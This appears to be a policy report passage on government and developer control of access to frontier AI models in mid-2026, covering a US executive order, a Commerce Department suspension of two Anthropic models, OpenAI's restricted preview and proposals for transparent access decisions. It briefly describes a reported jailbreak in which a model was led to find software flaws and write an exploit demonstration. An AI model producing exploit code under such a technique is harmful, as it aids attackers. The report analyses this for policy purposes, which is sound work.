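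Article 40 also covers data about a service and does not clearly give researchers a right to query or inspect a model. Harrington and Vermeulen think it could apply to AI products that the designated platforms offer. The research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested this by asking Microsoft for data on how the public used Copilot, its assistant built on GPT-4. A law for AI models should keep the outside vetting and the short list of reasons for refusal. It would also need deadlines and penalties, because for most projects a year's delay is in practice a refusal.

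### The June 2026 order

A government can stop a release altogether, which a research review board can't. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on models with advanced cyber abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public might have to wait much longer than 30 days, since these partners get the model first. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence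 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so an organisation that officials left off the list of partners could not use the order to challenge that decision.

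The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme fails if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order left that definition to the agencies.

RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts under published articles of the AI Act. RUSI accepts that governments can have legitimate reasons to see a model early, but objects that outsiders cannot see the American criteria. Hiding the test questions is justified, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. However, this does not explain why the public can't know what kind of ability the threshold is meant to detect.

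### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government soon went beyond the voluntary framework.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them off |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress question the decision |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
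| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

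In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow problem would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

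Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The administration said Amazon had raised concerns that Anthropic had not taken seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

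Both accounts could be true. Anthropic's tests suggest that closing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, but the company had an obvious interest in that result, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence to compare it with. He may have had good intelligence he could not publish. Unless someone independent had seen any such intelligence, outsiders could only choose which side to believe.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The controls on Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, stayed in place for four more days. The government presumably trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted safeguards that somebody had just bypassed.

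Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June that ended the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On Anthropic's account, then, its customers lost some useful help so that it could block something other models would do anyway. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

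### Did the government have the power to do it?

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule applies only if the owner "releases" the technology, which usually means revealing something like its source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 probably doesn't count, because users receive answers without seeing the weights or code.

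The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country do not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. So it is hard to see why a chatbot's answer should count as an export, as the government could argue, just because foreign companies can distill the model, meaning copy it by collecting its answers.

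Lutnick also relied on a rule about military-intelligence use by people from particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern, but called a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide. These are the right questions, and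 an applicant refused by a developer would want answers to much the same ones.

The letter also raised a legal requirement to consult other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review would have let someone outside the Commerce Department ask whether the evidence justified the decision, though it would not have made the decision public.

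Anthropic's customers had no quick way to challenge the decision. One of them, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left unsettled whether it could impose them again.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved partners

OpenAI faced a similar restriction on GPT-5.6 but agreed to it in advance. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve. OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages but had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) calls this the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed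 access list.

OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its announcement, saying that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had shared the partners' participation with the government. The public needs to know whether OpenAI only told the government who the partners were, which would leave the choice with OpenAI, or asked it to approve each one. Otherwise people can't tell whom to hold responsible for leaving an organisation out.

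OpenAI took part in the process but objected to it, arguing that such restrictions keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Sam Altman told his staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI said it had accepted the restriction because that seemed the best way to reach a wide release. The public release came only 13 days later.

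According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI had begun working with the government before the Anthropic shutdown, so fear was not its only motive. But by the time of the preview, the government had forced Anthropic's two best models offline, and OpenAI must have considered what would happen if it refused. The Next Web similarly says the shutdown gave the voluntary order "teeth".

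### The position in December 2026

The US government still takes part in access decisions mainly through agreements with companies. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest cyber tier together with the government, and leading developers signed the voluntary White House accord in September. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to powerful models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

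Agreements can change faster than laws, which is useful when models improve every few months. They also let the government negotiate different terms with each company. RUSI worries that a developer negotiating alone has little power to refuse, particularly after a public dispute with the government, and that trusted-partner status is commercially valuable. The government is also a customer. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Officials who want a company's model for their own work may judge that model's release differently from a competitor's.

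Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It has also started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

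By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability and on the number of tasks. But if it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code, it was easy to use and probably easy to find. The overall rating depends on how much weight each score gets. Companies should not set those weights alone, since a mild rating helps them keep their products on sale. Even so, a published scale would have given the government and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June and helped other people follow the argument.

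A reasonable system would divide the work. Developers would handle routine applications and close dangerous accounts, because nobody else can act as quickly. An independent body would distribute research access and hear appeals, so that companies don't decide who studies their products. A government would set minimum standards and could block a release in an emergency, with written reasons and a fixed end date. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", which left Anthropic to show that it should end, whereas a fixed end date would have required the government to justify extending it.

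### What a checkable decision would publish

Whoever decides on access should publish the criteria before applications open, so that nobody can change them later to favour an applicant. After each round, they should publish enough for an outsider to see how they applied the criteria. The figures below are for an invented research programme.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 400 |
| Accepted | 100 |
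| Refused because the applicant was ineligible | 80 |
| Refused because the research design was weak | 130 |
| Refused because of a safety or security risk | 10 |
| Refused because the money ran out | 80 |
| Applications from which a reviewer withdrew because of a conflict | 9 |
| Appeals | 24 |
| Successful appeals | 6 |

These numbers would allow a simple test for bias. Suppose 80 of the applicants wanted to check the company's own safety claims, and 8 of them (10%) got access. Of the other 320, 92 (about 29%) got access. If both groups had had the same chance of getting access, a gap this large would arise less than once in 1,000 rounds. The proposals to check safety claims might still have been weaker. To find out, an outside panel could review a sample of accepted and refused proposals without knowing what the company had decided.

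A small programme would need to combine results from several rounds. With 40 applicants, 10 awards and 8 critical proposals, at most one critical proposal would succeed about a third of the time by chance alone.

The reasons for refusal matter as much as the totals. If proposals were refused because the money ran out, the program needs a larger budget. If most were refused as ineligible, the rules may be excluding good researchers or the instructions may be unclear. Readers would learn almost nothing from a category such as "not a priority", and a company could use it for every unwelcome proposal.

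Whoever decides on access should disclose, as well as the number of conflicts of interest, whether reviewers work for the developer, own its shares or compete with an applicant, and how many awards went to the developer's existing customers. They should also state who heard appeals and how long the appeals took. The appeals procedure may be a formality if nobody ever wins, and a high success rate suggests that the first reviewers are careless. Harrington and Vermeulen also propose that companies report how often they act against registered researchers' accounts, and why.

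Some details should stay private. In a small programme, a table broken down by country and topic could identify a rejected applicant, so the publisher should merge the smallest categories. Organisations with access to a powerful cyber model may not want attackers to know they have it. An independent auditor could see the full list and report whether whoever decides on access had followed their own criteria.

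Although the NSA's test is classified, the government could publish how many models it has assessed, how many it has designated as covered and how long it has held each one, without revealing a question or a score. It could also publish how many proposed partners it has refused, with a general reason for each refusal.
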